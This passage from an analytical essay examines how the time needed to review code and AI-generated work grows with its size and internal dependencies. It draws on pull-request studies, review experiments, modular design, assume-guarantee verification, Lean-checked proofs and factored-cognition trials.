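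### What expertise changes

Experienced reviewers seem to cope with far more than four items, and psychologists have two explanations. One is chunking. A novice may read the function that fills missing readings as a loop, a test, a sum and a division, while an experienced programmer stores it as one chunk, "replace blanks with the average". The other is *long-term working memory*, which Ericsson and Kintsch proposed in 1995. According to this theory, skilled people store what they are working on in long-term memory, in a form they can retrieve quickly, and need to hold only the retrieval cues in mind. An expert who knows a program well may therefore be able to recall what function 3 does without having kept it in mind since reading it.

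This is a strong objection to calculating review time from a limit of four chunks. The laboratory studies also gave participants little chance to use expertise. Crichton and colleagues used random programs with no familiar patterns to recognize, and Baum and colleagues deliberately chose code that their participants hadn't worked on. A developer reviewing a change to a program they have maintained for years would probably recognize more patterns and know the code better.

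But larger chunks don't necessarily change the exponent. An expert who packs ten steps into each chunk can hold 40 steps instead of four, but reaches the same limit when the work is ten times as long. Avoiding this requires chunks that grow with the work, as when an expert groups functions into modules and modules into a whole program. This is easier when the work has clear modules than in the web, where any function may change what the others rely on.

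Expert memory also depends on familiarity. Kintsch and van Dijk predicted that readers would have to take in unfamiliar material in smaller chunks, though they knew of no experiment that had tested this. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work didn't write it and may be seeing much of it for the first time, so they may lack the long-term knowledge that an author builds up while writing.

Chunking may hide errors. An expert who recognizes "replace blanks with the average" at a glance could miss that the function includes false zeros when it calculates the average. To catch the mistake, they have to examine the parts of the chunk together with the earlier function that wrote the zeros.

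## What code review data show about size, coupling and time

Software teams keep dated records of their reviews, which could show whether larger changes take disproportionately long to check. Most of these records give calendar time and contain little about how closely anyone read the code. Large changes get through review almost as quickly as small ones, but this doesn't establish how much time a careful check would take.

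### Size and time to merge

A *pull request* is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review. *Merging* it adds the changes to the shared program. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They removed those that changed no text or merged instantly, which left 826,259. Half of these changed 22 lines or fewer, and half merged within 18 hours.

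Kudrjavets and colleagues found a weak correlation between the size of a pull request and its time to merge, though they had expected a moderate one. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if larger pull requests always take longer and about 0 if size and time are unrelated, was 0.26. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across ten programming languages and was almost the same on every day of the week. The researchers concluded that programmers can't speed up a merge by making a pull request smaller.

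The correlation was weak, but it was positive in every language and in all eight projects that the researchers checked on other review platforms. Of two of the GitHub pull requests picked at random, the larger would take longer to merge about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if size made no difference.

A rank correlation measures how reliably larger pull requests take longer to merge, but estimating how much longer also requires the spread of the data. Nine in ten pull requests changed at most 381 lines, 17 times the median, and nine in ten merged within 318 hours, 18 times the median. Because size and time are spread almost equally, a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.27. This assumes that both follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published percentiles well. A pull request ten times as large would then take 1.9 times as long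 to merge, which is much slower than linear growth.

### Why time to merge isn't review time

Time to merge runs from when the author submits the pull request to when somebody merges it. It includes the wait for a reviewer, the reviewer's reading, the author's corrections and the automated tests. Kudrjavets and colleagues suggest that the review itself may be a minor part of the total.

If so, even very fast growth in reading time could be hard to see in the total review time. Suppose a 22-line pull request waits 17 hours and takes ten minutes to read. If reading time grows linearly with length, a 220-line pull request takes 100 minutes. With the same wait, the total rises from 17.2 hours to 18.7, so it grows with length to the power of 0.04. If reading time grows with the square of length, the larger pull request takes 1,000 minutes, and the exponent for the total is only 0.29.

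That is close to the figure for GitHub, but only by chance, because the waits and reading times are invented. An exponent of 0.27 could also arise if reading time grew linearly with size and reviewers put off large pull requests until they had a free afternoon.

Some of the other delays come after a reviewer has approved the work. GitHub projects didn't record approvals consistently, so the researchers used 401,790 reviews from Gerrit and Phabricator, two review tools that did. The correlation between size and time to approval ranged from 0.11 to 0.32 across the eight projects. In each project it was within 0.02 of the correlation between size and time to merge, so delays after approval don't explain why the correlation is weak. But time to approval includes the wait for a reviewer and any rounds of correction.

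Differences between organisations can also outweigh the effect of size. In projects owned by Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Square, the median pull request had 43 lines and merged in about 14 hours, compared with 20 lines and about 17 hours in other projects. Kudrjavets and colleagues attribute the companies' speed to deadlines and performance targets, which affect both how soon people start a review and how long they spend on it.

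The number of lines is also a poor measure of the number of steps. The researchers randomly sampled 100 pull requests with unusually many lines. Of these, 31 contained new code, 25 mainly moved or renamed existing code, and 12 copied existing changes to another version of the program. Others updated outside libraries, merged branches of the project or deleted unused code. Renaming one function in 500 places changes 500 lines, but a reviewer may have only one decision to judge. If the largest pull requests tend to contain fewer steps per line, review time per line will fall with size even if review time per step doesn't.

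Programmers also choose how to divide their work, and may split it into several pull requests if they expect a difficult review. The large pull requests that remain may therefore be easier to review than their size suggests. The records don't show how review would have gone if the split work had been submitted as one pull request.

### Whether reviewers check large changes less closely

Review time can also appear to grow slowly if reviewers check large changes less thoroughly. Comments give a rough indication of whether they do. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, including only pull requests that changed at least two files. In its statistical model, each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any particular file receives a comment (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 8.7%.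 The odds for each file are therefore 81% lower in a pull request with 20 files than in one with two. If comments are rare, the larger pull request has ten times as many files but only about twice as many files with comments.

This pattern would appear if reviewers were spreading their attention more thinly, but there are other explanations. A reviewer may have read an uncommented file carefully and found nothing wrong. Large pull requests may also include many files with trivial edits, and this model doesn't adjust for the number of lines changed in each file.

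*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) did make that adjustment. The study started with 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, of which only 26,685 (12%) had any review comments. In its model, 100 more new lines in a file roughly double the odds that the file receives a comment. A file with 110 new lines has eleven times as many new lines to check as one with ten, so comments don't seem to increase in proportion to length over this range. However, the model wasn't designed to test this, and it assumes that each extra line multiplies the odds by the same factor.

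Errors that reviewers missed would be better evidence than comments. Rahman and colleagues tried to identify them by marking a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request that changed it fixed a bug in it. The share of files with a latent bug was above 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and above 59% in those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context, while very large ones give them too much to read.

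This measure doesn't establish how many errors the reviewers missed. The later fix may concern a bug that was already in the file before the pull request, and the researchers identified fixes by looking for words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in programmers' descriptions of their changes. They also considered only files that somebody changed again, and 57% of those had a latent bug by this definition. A file that developers change constantly could easily get the label even if the earlier review was thorough.

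#### An experiment on the order of files

Fregnan and colleagues measured missed errors directly by planting two errors in a code change and asking 106 people, mostly software developers, to review it. The change had five files of similar length (44 to 63 lines). One error denied customers at membership level 2 a discount that the documentation promised them. The other added an extra charge to UK deliveries. The researchers put one error in the first file and the other in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants.

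| Error | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Extra delivery charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position made a statistically significant difference for the missing discount (p = 0.011) but not for the delivery charge (p = 0.35). The reported odds of finding the missing discount were 64% lower, but the chance of finding it fell by only about two fifths.

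The first file was visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Visible time can include more than reading, since someone might leave the first file on the screen while working out what the change is for. But both the time and the discount result suggest that people checked the last file less closely.

Dependencies can't easily explain this drop in detection. The two files with errors were unconnected, and the researchers minimized links between files that weren't next to each other. A similar drop could therefore occur in a review of twelve unrelated unit conversions, so a falling detection rate in longer work isn't, by itself, evidence of coupling.

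Baum and colleagues' experiment also suggests that reviewers are less thorough when changes are larger. Nobody can say how much this lowers the exponent for the GitHub data, because Kudrjavets and colleagues did not measure what the reviewers found or missed.

### Splitting a change and grouping its files

If dependencies slow reviewers down, changing how the work is divided should affect how long they take. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) tested this with 28 participants: twelve professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. They reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files of a simple arcade game. The change gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved a piece of code that several enemies shared. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and half received a separate pull request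 for each. The code contained three planted errors, so each group of 14 could have found up to 42 in total.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 20 | 17 | 0.60 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.40 |
| Median review time | 13.9 min | 12.7 min | 0.66 |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. One false alarm came from a participant who reviewed the combined change and claimed that only one class used a certain function, when others used it too. That is a mistake about a dependency, and separating the jobs might make such mistakes less likely. But there were only seven false alarms, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so the difference could be due to chance.

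The difference in review time was not significant, but individual times varied so much that splitting could still have an effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the results are compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in review time to a 27% increase.

The change was also too small for splitting to save much. Dividing it into two pull requests removed no dependencies and mainly showed reviewers which parts they could consider separately. Suppose a reviewer needs five seconds to rule out a connection between two files. Seven files form 21 pairs, but only nine pairs remain within groups of three and four, so splitting saves one minute. Splitting 70 files into two groups of 35 would save 102 minutes. An experiment with seven files can't show whether reviewers of large changes save time on this scale.

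Splitting the change may even have slowed reviewers down. The six people in each group who found one particular error took an average of 4.4 minutes to find it with one pull request and 6.5 minutes with two. The difference wasn't significant, but di Biase and colleagues suggest that participants had to rebuild context when they moved to the other pull request.

Changing the order of files could reduce this effort without splitting the work. Most review tools list files alphabetically, which can put a function and the code that relies on it far apart. Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026). Only 10% thought alphabetical order was best, 58% said it made them switch context more often, and 64% worried it might make them miss bugs. Two thirds wanted tools that could group files by their dependencies or let reviewers choose the order.

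These are opinions, and reviewers may misjudge what affects them. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, 73% of participants thought the position of the missing discount had made no difference to whether they found it.

In a separate study from the survey, the same researchers analyzed project records and found only a small association between a file's position and later bug fixes. The share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, and the correlation was 0.02. Neither study compared alphabetical order with an order based on dependencies, so they don't show whether grouping related files would save reviewers time.

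### A firm that doubled its output with AI

AI coding tools can increase the amount of review by producing more changes or changes that are harder to check. Only the added difficulty is relevant to the scaling exponent. If a team has to review twice as many unrelated pull requests and each takes as long as before, the total time doubles.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the pull requests each merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

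The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review on average, and the pull requests were also larger.

| | Before the increase | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
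| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment hardly changed, so almost all of the fall in human review was in reviews with written comments.

#### More changes or harder changes

The increase in pull requests is enough to explain that fall. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase. If every reviewer kept commenting on the same number while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the proportion with comments would halve, from 39% to about 20%. The actual figure was 21%. The fall could have happened even if every AI-written change was as easy to understand as earlier human-written changes.

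Reviewers probably also spent less time on each line. Each reviewer had to cover about 1.5 times as many pull requests as before, excluding those that no person reviewed, and the median pull request was 1.7 times as long. If human-reviewed pull requests grew as much as the rest, each reviewer had about 2.7 times as many lines to cover. He and colleagues didn't measure reviewing hours, which would have had to grow by the same factor to keep the time per line unchanged.

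Some evidence suggests that AI-written changes were also harder to review. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-written ones took longer to get through review, after adjusting for the number of lines and files. When developers started using AI, the average review time for their pull requests rose by about 12%, but that comparison doesn't adjust for size.

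A backlog alone can't easily explain the difference within a single month, because the same backlog affects both kinds of pull request. But the review times are calendar times, measured from the first human review until somebody merges or closes the pull request. Reviewers might give AI-written changes lower priority, or someone who submits code they didn't write might need longer to answer questions about it. Either would lengthen the review without requiring more of the reviewer's attention.

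Lighter review didn't lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work decreased slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found, or the comments people stopped writing may have prevented few errors. He et al. also warn that their measures miss many defects, including those nobody has noticed yet and those that make the code harder to maintain. Their data therefore don't show whether review remained as effective.

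#### Older and newer code

Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, including a core program from 2012, output rose by only 12%, which wasn't statistically significant. Old programs often accumulate dependencies, as Iron Bridge's did, so coupling might explain part of this gap.

But He and colleagues didn't measure coupling, and the newer code also uses more modern technology, which AI tools may handle better. The figures count how many pull requests people submitted, not how long others took to review them. It would be more useful to count the dependencies in each repository and compare review times for pull requests of similar size, and the company's records may already contain the necessary data.

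### Limits on estimating the exponent

The exponent of about 0.27 for merge times on GitHub sets no upper limit on how fast review time grows, because merge times include waiting, which can hide even quadratic growth. Baum and colleagues' exponent of 0.57 is more informative because they measured the time spent reviewing, but they didn't hold thoroughness fixed. If reviewers could have found more of the defects in the large change by spending longer, the exponent at fixed thoroughness would be higher than 0.57, but it could still be below 1, equal to 1 or well above 1.

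Most of the records also cover a narrow range of sizes. Nine in ten of the GitHub pull requests changed 381 lines or fewer, which is less than the length of the average file at Iron Bridge. Dependencies may add noticeable review time only in longer work, so even accurate review times for ordinary pull requests might look linear and be a poor guide to reviewing several days of an AI agent's work.

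None of these studies of pull requests counted the dependencies within each change. In their data, a chain of twelve functions and a web of twelve functions would look the same if they had equal numbers of lines and files. An exponent estimated from such data would average over many kinds of structure and could change if programmers started submitting more tightly coupled work.

Researchers could adapt Fregnan and colleagues' experiment to separate the effects of length and coupling. They could prepare versions with five, ten and 20 files, once with few links between files and once with many, and plant the same kinds of errors in each. The software already records how long each file is on the screen. Comparing reviewers who found the same share of the errors would show whether the extra links raised the exponent or only added a fixed amount of time per file.

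## Interfaces and stated premises that let parts be checked alone

A reviewer spends less time on dependencies if each part relies on only a few facts about the others and the author has written those facts down. The agent in the first example did this by splitting its twelve functions into three groups and describing each finished table in one line. The time saved depends on how short the descriptions are and on who checks that they are true.

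### Two ways to divide one program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text and lists all *circular shifts* of all lines in alphabetical order. A circular shift moves words from the front of a line to the end, so "cheap night rate" also appears as "night rate cheap" and "rate cheap night".

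The first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines and packs them into the computer's memory, another makes a table of where each shift begins, a third sorts that table, and a fourth prints the result. A fifth runs the other four in order. The modules work directly on shared tables, so each relies on how the others store data. Parnas writes that one has to know something about the input, shifting and sorting modules to understand the printing module.

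In the second division, each module hides a decision from the rest, a principle that Parnas calls *information hiding*. Only a line storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 5. They call the shifting module in the same way to get characters from the shifts. A reviewer of the printing module needs to know what these calls return, but not how the other modules produce the results.

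Parnas listed five decisions that might change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision | Modules affected, first division | Modules affected, second division |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keep all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Pack characters four to a unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Index the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
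| Sort the whole list in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

Both divisions could produce the same running program, but they differ in what a person has to know to read one part of it. Parnas didn't time any readers, though, and he says it is his subjective judgment that the second division is easier to understand. He also estimates that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so it is a small test of a method meant for large systems.

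He also found a mistake in his own interface. It required the shifting module to list the shifts in a particular order, although the rest of the program didn't need one. An unnecessary requirement like this gives reviewers one more fact to check, and later modules may come to rely on it.

### How large a module should be

If a reviewer must check every pair of steps within a module and every pair of modules, review time is shortest at a particular module size. The calculation below is an illustration and assumes every check takes the same time.

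Suppose n steps form modules of s steps each. There are n/s modules, and each contains about s²/2 pairs of steps, so

number of checks = ns/2 + n²/(2s²).

The first term counts pairs of steps within modules and grows with s, while the second counts pairs of modules and shrinks with s. The total is lowest when s³ = 2n, so the best module size is s = (2n)^(1/3), which is 20 for 4,000 steps.

| Steps per module | Pairs within modules | Pairs of modules | Total checks |
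|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 320,000 | 330,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 800 | 200,800 |
| 4,000 (no division) | 8,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 |

At the best module size, the number of checks grows as n^(4/3). Eight times as many steps then need 16 times as many checks, compared with 64 times without modules. The modules also have to grow, from 20 steps to 40. If they stayed at 20, checking pairs of modules would eventually take up most of the time, and the exponent would tend to 2 again.

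Nested modules can make review time grow linearly with the number of steps. Suppose every ten steps form a group, every ten groups form a larger group, and so on. As in Hora's watch, 1,000 steps make 111 groups. Each group has ten members, so it has 45 pairs to check, for a total of 4,995 checks. A million steps make 111,111 groups and need 4,999,995 checks, which is still about five per step.

This requires interfaces that don't grow with the groups they describe. The interface of a group of 100,000 steps has to contain as few facts as that of a group of ten. If each interface instead contained one fact per step, and the reviewer had to compare every fact in one group with every fact in its neighbours, the number of comparisons would return to n(n − 1)/2.

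### Checking each part under stated assumptions

Computer scientists who prove programs correct use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to check parts separately. They first show that a component has a required property whenever certain assumptions hold, then that the rest of the system satisfies those assumptions. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes the first claim as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, meaning that in any system that satisfies assumption A, component M guarantees property P.

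Suppose the meter program has a cleaning function and a billing function, and it must never charge a household twice for the same hour. The reviewer first checks that the billing function never double-charges if its input has at most one row per household per hour. Then they check that the cleaning function's output always meets that condition. They never have to consider the code of both functions at once.

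Parts that run at the same time may need assumptions about each other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a starts at 12 and b at 18, b becomes 6, then a becomes 6, and the answer is 6.

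In a more detailed version, the first process copies b before subtracting the copy from a. If b changed in between, the process would subtract an outdated number. It is therefore correct only if b stays the same while a is larger, and the second process needs the corresponding assumption about a. The reviewer checks each detailed process under its own assumption, then checks that the two simple processes together satisfy both assumptions. They do, because each number changes only when it is larger. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to consider every order in which the detailed steps could run, though the full theorem has further conditions.

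#### When each part relies on the other

Abadi and Lamport show why two parts can't always be approved just because each guarantees what the other assumes. Suppose c and d both start at 0, and one process keeps copying d into c while another keeps copying c into d.

Suppose the first process guarantees that c will always be 0 if d always is, and the second guarantees that d will always be 0 if c always is. The reviewer can conclude that both numbers stay at 0, because whichever process changed its number first would have violated its guarantee while the other's still held.

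Now suppose the first process guarantees that c will eventually be 1 if d eventually is, and the second guarantees that d will eventually be 1 if c eventually is. The same two processes also satisfy these guarantees, but neither number ever becomes 1. "Always 0" is a *safety property*, which means it can fail only at a particular moment, so if it fails, there must be a first failure. Failure to reach 1 doesn't happen at a particular moment, so the circular argument can't be resolved by looking for a first failure.

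The meter program's loop between estimated readings and bills has the same weakness. Each function might be accurate if the other is, but that doesn't show that either is accurate. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the loop, such as actual readings for some of the missing hours.

#### Whether it saves work

An assumption saves review time only if it is much shorter than the part it describes. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for one class of communicating programs, that a suitable assumption exists whenever the combined system is correct. But the proof uses the entire other component as the assumption, which would save a reviewer no time. In many systems the assumptions can be exponentially smaller than the full model, according to *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), although the advantage shrinks as the assumptions grow. Users also traditionally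 had to write the assumptions by hand, which *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) describes as a strong practical limitation.

In *Composition*, Lamport (1998) is more sceptical of dividing a proof by component than he was in his earlier paper with Abadi. He argues that the division only rearranges the proof's steps and adds the work of inventing the assumptions and checking that they hold. He considers it worthwhile if the components become small enough for a computer to check automatically, and unavoidable if a component will be used in several different systems.

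Lamport also offers two rules of thumb that together imply that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. The proof has to show that the system preserves an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout its operation. The first rule is that the proof's length is proportional to the length of the description times the length of the invariant. The second is that the invariant's length is proportional to the length of the description. He expected the proof for a 1,900-line description of a computer's memory protocol to be about 1,500 times as long as the proof for a 50-line algorithm. He thought better abstractions would rarely shorten a proof by more than a factor of five, and its length would still grow with the square of the description's length.

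These are one expert's expectations about proof length, and he doesn't report how long anyone took to read the proofs. But they give reason to doubt that every system can have the short interfaces that the nested modules require. In a memory protocol, a change in one component can affect many others, and a short description may leave out something they depend on.

### Proofs with named steps

Readers of a proof written in ordinary prose often have to work out which earlier facts a sentence relies on. Lamport's *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) recommends numbering the steps, naming the facts that justify each one, and giving any difficult step its own numbered subproof.

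He demonstrates this on a four-sentence textbook proof that a function is increasing on an interval if its slope is positive there. The proof begins by choosing two different points in the interval. Written as a numbered step, this choice needs a justification, but none exists because the book's definition allows an interval with one point or none. The author meant that it is enough to prove the result for any two such points. Expanding another step reveals an unstated reliance on a theorem 36 pages earlier.

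The numbering also limits where a reader has to look. The proof of step 3.3.4 may cite steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, which belongs to the subproof of step 2. The statement of step 2 therefore works as an interface to its subproof. Lamport suggests four to ten steps per level. With three levels of ten, each of the 1,000 lowest steps can rely on at most 27 earlier steps, compared with up to 999 in an unstructured proof. Making the proof ten times as long adds one level and at most nine more possible premises per step, so the total number of possible dependencies grows only slightly faster than the proof.

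The first structured version of the textbook proof took up about 40% more space than the original. Lamport's evidence that the method catches errors is anecdotal. One mathematician used it to look for a known error in another textbook, and found the error only after hours of work, when he typed up his handwritten proof for Lamport to read. One referee found long structured proofs tedious, while another thought the format might be the only way to make such proofs both detailed and readable.

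### Proofs that a computer checks

In 2011, Lamport expected that it would be decades before writing a machine-checked proof was no harder than writing a careful informal one. AI models now do some of the writing. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, some with proofs in Lean. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant. An author writes the definitions and steps in a formal language, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows from them.

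A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose a theorem states that every number in a certain class has some property, but a mistake in the definition leaves the class empty. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Checking the translation can take much less work than reading the proof. OpenAI had released ten other results in August, with Lean proofs. A reader checking their translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze. The reader must also understand the definitions those statements rely on. The model that found the arguments also formalized them, according to OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The translation therefore needs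 independent review, since the same misunderstanding could affect both an argument and its formalization.

For a manuscript without a formal proof, specialists have to follow the argument. About 42% of the main results in the October release had a formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. A day after the release, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 more. Lean is well suited to catching sign errors. The three manuscripts may have shared an argument, since one error led to the removal of all three, but Techno-Science doesn't explain the connection.

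If a proof becomes ten times as long but proves the same statement from the same definitions, checking its correctness with Lean need not take people any longer. Lean can also re-check everything that relies on a corrected step. But if a new theory introduces hundreds of definitions that build on one another, people have to review those definitions and how they depend on each other, and changing one may alter the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

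Mathematicians also want more from review than a check of correctness. Lean doesn't establish that a result is new or important. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release maintains that machine-written arguments still require human understanding and collective verification, Exame reports. The group didn't endorse the results. Major results usually take months or years of expert review before mathematicians accept them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, but this is elapsed time rather than hours spent reviewing.

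### Linking each step to its premises

Most AI reasoning is in ordinary language, where an author can leave premises unstated. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models identify the *premises* of each step in finished solutions to maths problems. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify that step.

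The model then checked the step alone for mathematical errors and checked it against its premises for logical inconsistencies. If it found neither but at least one premise was wrong, the method labelled the step an *accumulation error*. This is the same idea as the propagation error in *Faith and Fate*.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on solutions to school, competition and synthetic problems. They compared it with asking a model to classify each step in one go, given all the earlier steps. The table gives two models' accuracy on incorrect solutions to school problems.

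| Model | What it sees | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises it identified | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Premises it identified | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report an overall gain of 6 to 16 percentage points, but their detailed results vary more. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on the school problems, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on the competition problems. These are old models, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the accuracy figures. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of showing a model less text, because the new method also split the classification into separate questions and found accumulation errors by following the links. Those changes could account for much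 of the improvement in that column.

The method also raised more false alarms. On correctly solved competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. A person who had to investigate every flagged step would check about 220 of every 1,000 correct steps, up from about 40.

Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels. As in the agent logs, planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. With its own premises, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in school solutions with planted errors and 65% in solutions with natural ones.

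Finding the premises after the work is finished can bring back quadratic growth. One version of the method asked about every pair of steps and was usually less precise. The main version asked one question per step but included all the earlier steps in each question, so the total amount of text still grew with the square of the length. A computer does this reading instead of the reviewer, but if it misses a premise, a sound step can become impossible to verify. GPT-4o found about 94% of the premises in the school problems. If misses were independent, it would find all the premises of a three-premise step about 83% of the time.

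Chen and colleagues found that errors are easier to trace when each step's inputs are visible. Together with the gains from premise links, this suggests that a reviewer should see what a step relies on and little else. An author who records the premises while writing the step can provide them without having to search for them later.

### What interfaces cost

People have to write and review each interface. With 4,000 steps in modules of 20, there are 200 interfaces, which take 200 hours at an hour each. At five seconds per check, the 60,000 checks take another 83 hours. The total of about 283 hours is far below the 11,000 hours needed to check all 8 million pairs.

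For small pieces of work, interfaces may take more time than they save. Dividing twelve functions into three groups of four leaves 18 pairs of functions within groups and three pairs of groups to check, a total of 21 checks instead of 66. At the same speed, this saves less than four minutes, and writing three careful interfaces would probably take longer. The code change in the splitting experiment was also too small for splitting to save much time.

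If someone changes a module but not its interface, a reviewer only has to check that the module still satisfies the interface. If the interface changes, the reviewer also has to check everything that relies on it. An interface that specifies too much makes such changes more likely, as Parnas's unnecessary ordering of the shifts could have done.

Making sure that an interface is complete is harder. The one-line description of the meter table, for instance, doesn't mention the time zone. To find out whether anything else is missing, someone who understands both sides may have to read the code that the interface was supposed to let them ignore. Lean rejects a proof that needs an unstated assumption, but an interface in ordinary language has no such test, so an omission may go unnoticed until the bills are wrong.

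## Tests of judging one part at a time, and errors that lie between parts

A reviewer who sees only one part of the work can't notice what that part's interface leaves out. A few experiments have tested how much this matters by asking people to judge small pieces of a problem without seeing the rest. They draw on *factored cognition*, the idea that many people or AI models who each see one piece might together do work that none of them understands as a whole.

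### Arguments about film reviews

The non-profit research group Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument one part at a time in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with a few subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against the subclaims.

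Each judge saw a single step of the argument, either one subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, which the judge had to assume were true. At least four judges rated each step, and Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed. The 49 arguments had 207 steps, or about four each.

The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Simpler arguments, with quotes but no subclaims, had an accuracy of 65%, so splitting the argument further had no clear benefit. The longer arguments also required about 32 judgments per claim to assess reviews that one person could read in a few minutes.

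Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of the settings. In eight cases, the judges overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was excited about its spread, but he was excited because of its artistic treatment of history. The mistake was in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quote from the review stated it.

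In another case, the quotes called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high-school students. Other passages showed that they were adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit in a short quote. Adding judges wouldn't help much with errors like this, because every judge sees the same misleading fragment.

More judges would reduce the effect of random mistakes, which matter more in longer arguments because one wrongly rejected step is enough to get a sound argument rejected. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the number of judges needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so total review time grows slightly faster than linearly.

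### Relays and book summaries

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a related experiment in which people took turns working on programming problems. One participant recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Its interface is very short, since it takes a number and returns "yes" or "no". However, participants in the relay were producing work rather than reviewing it, and a primality test is unusually easy to separate from the rest of a problem.

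Novels are much harder to separate into parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which could itself be a set of summaries. Judgments from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

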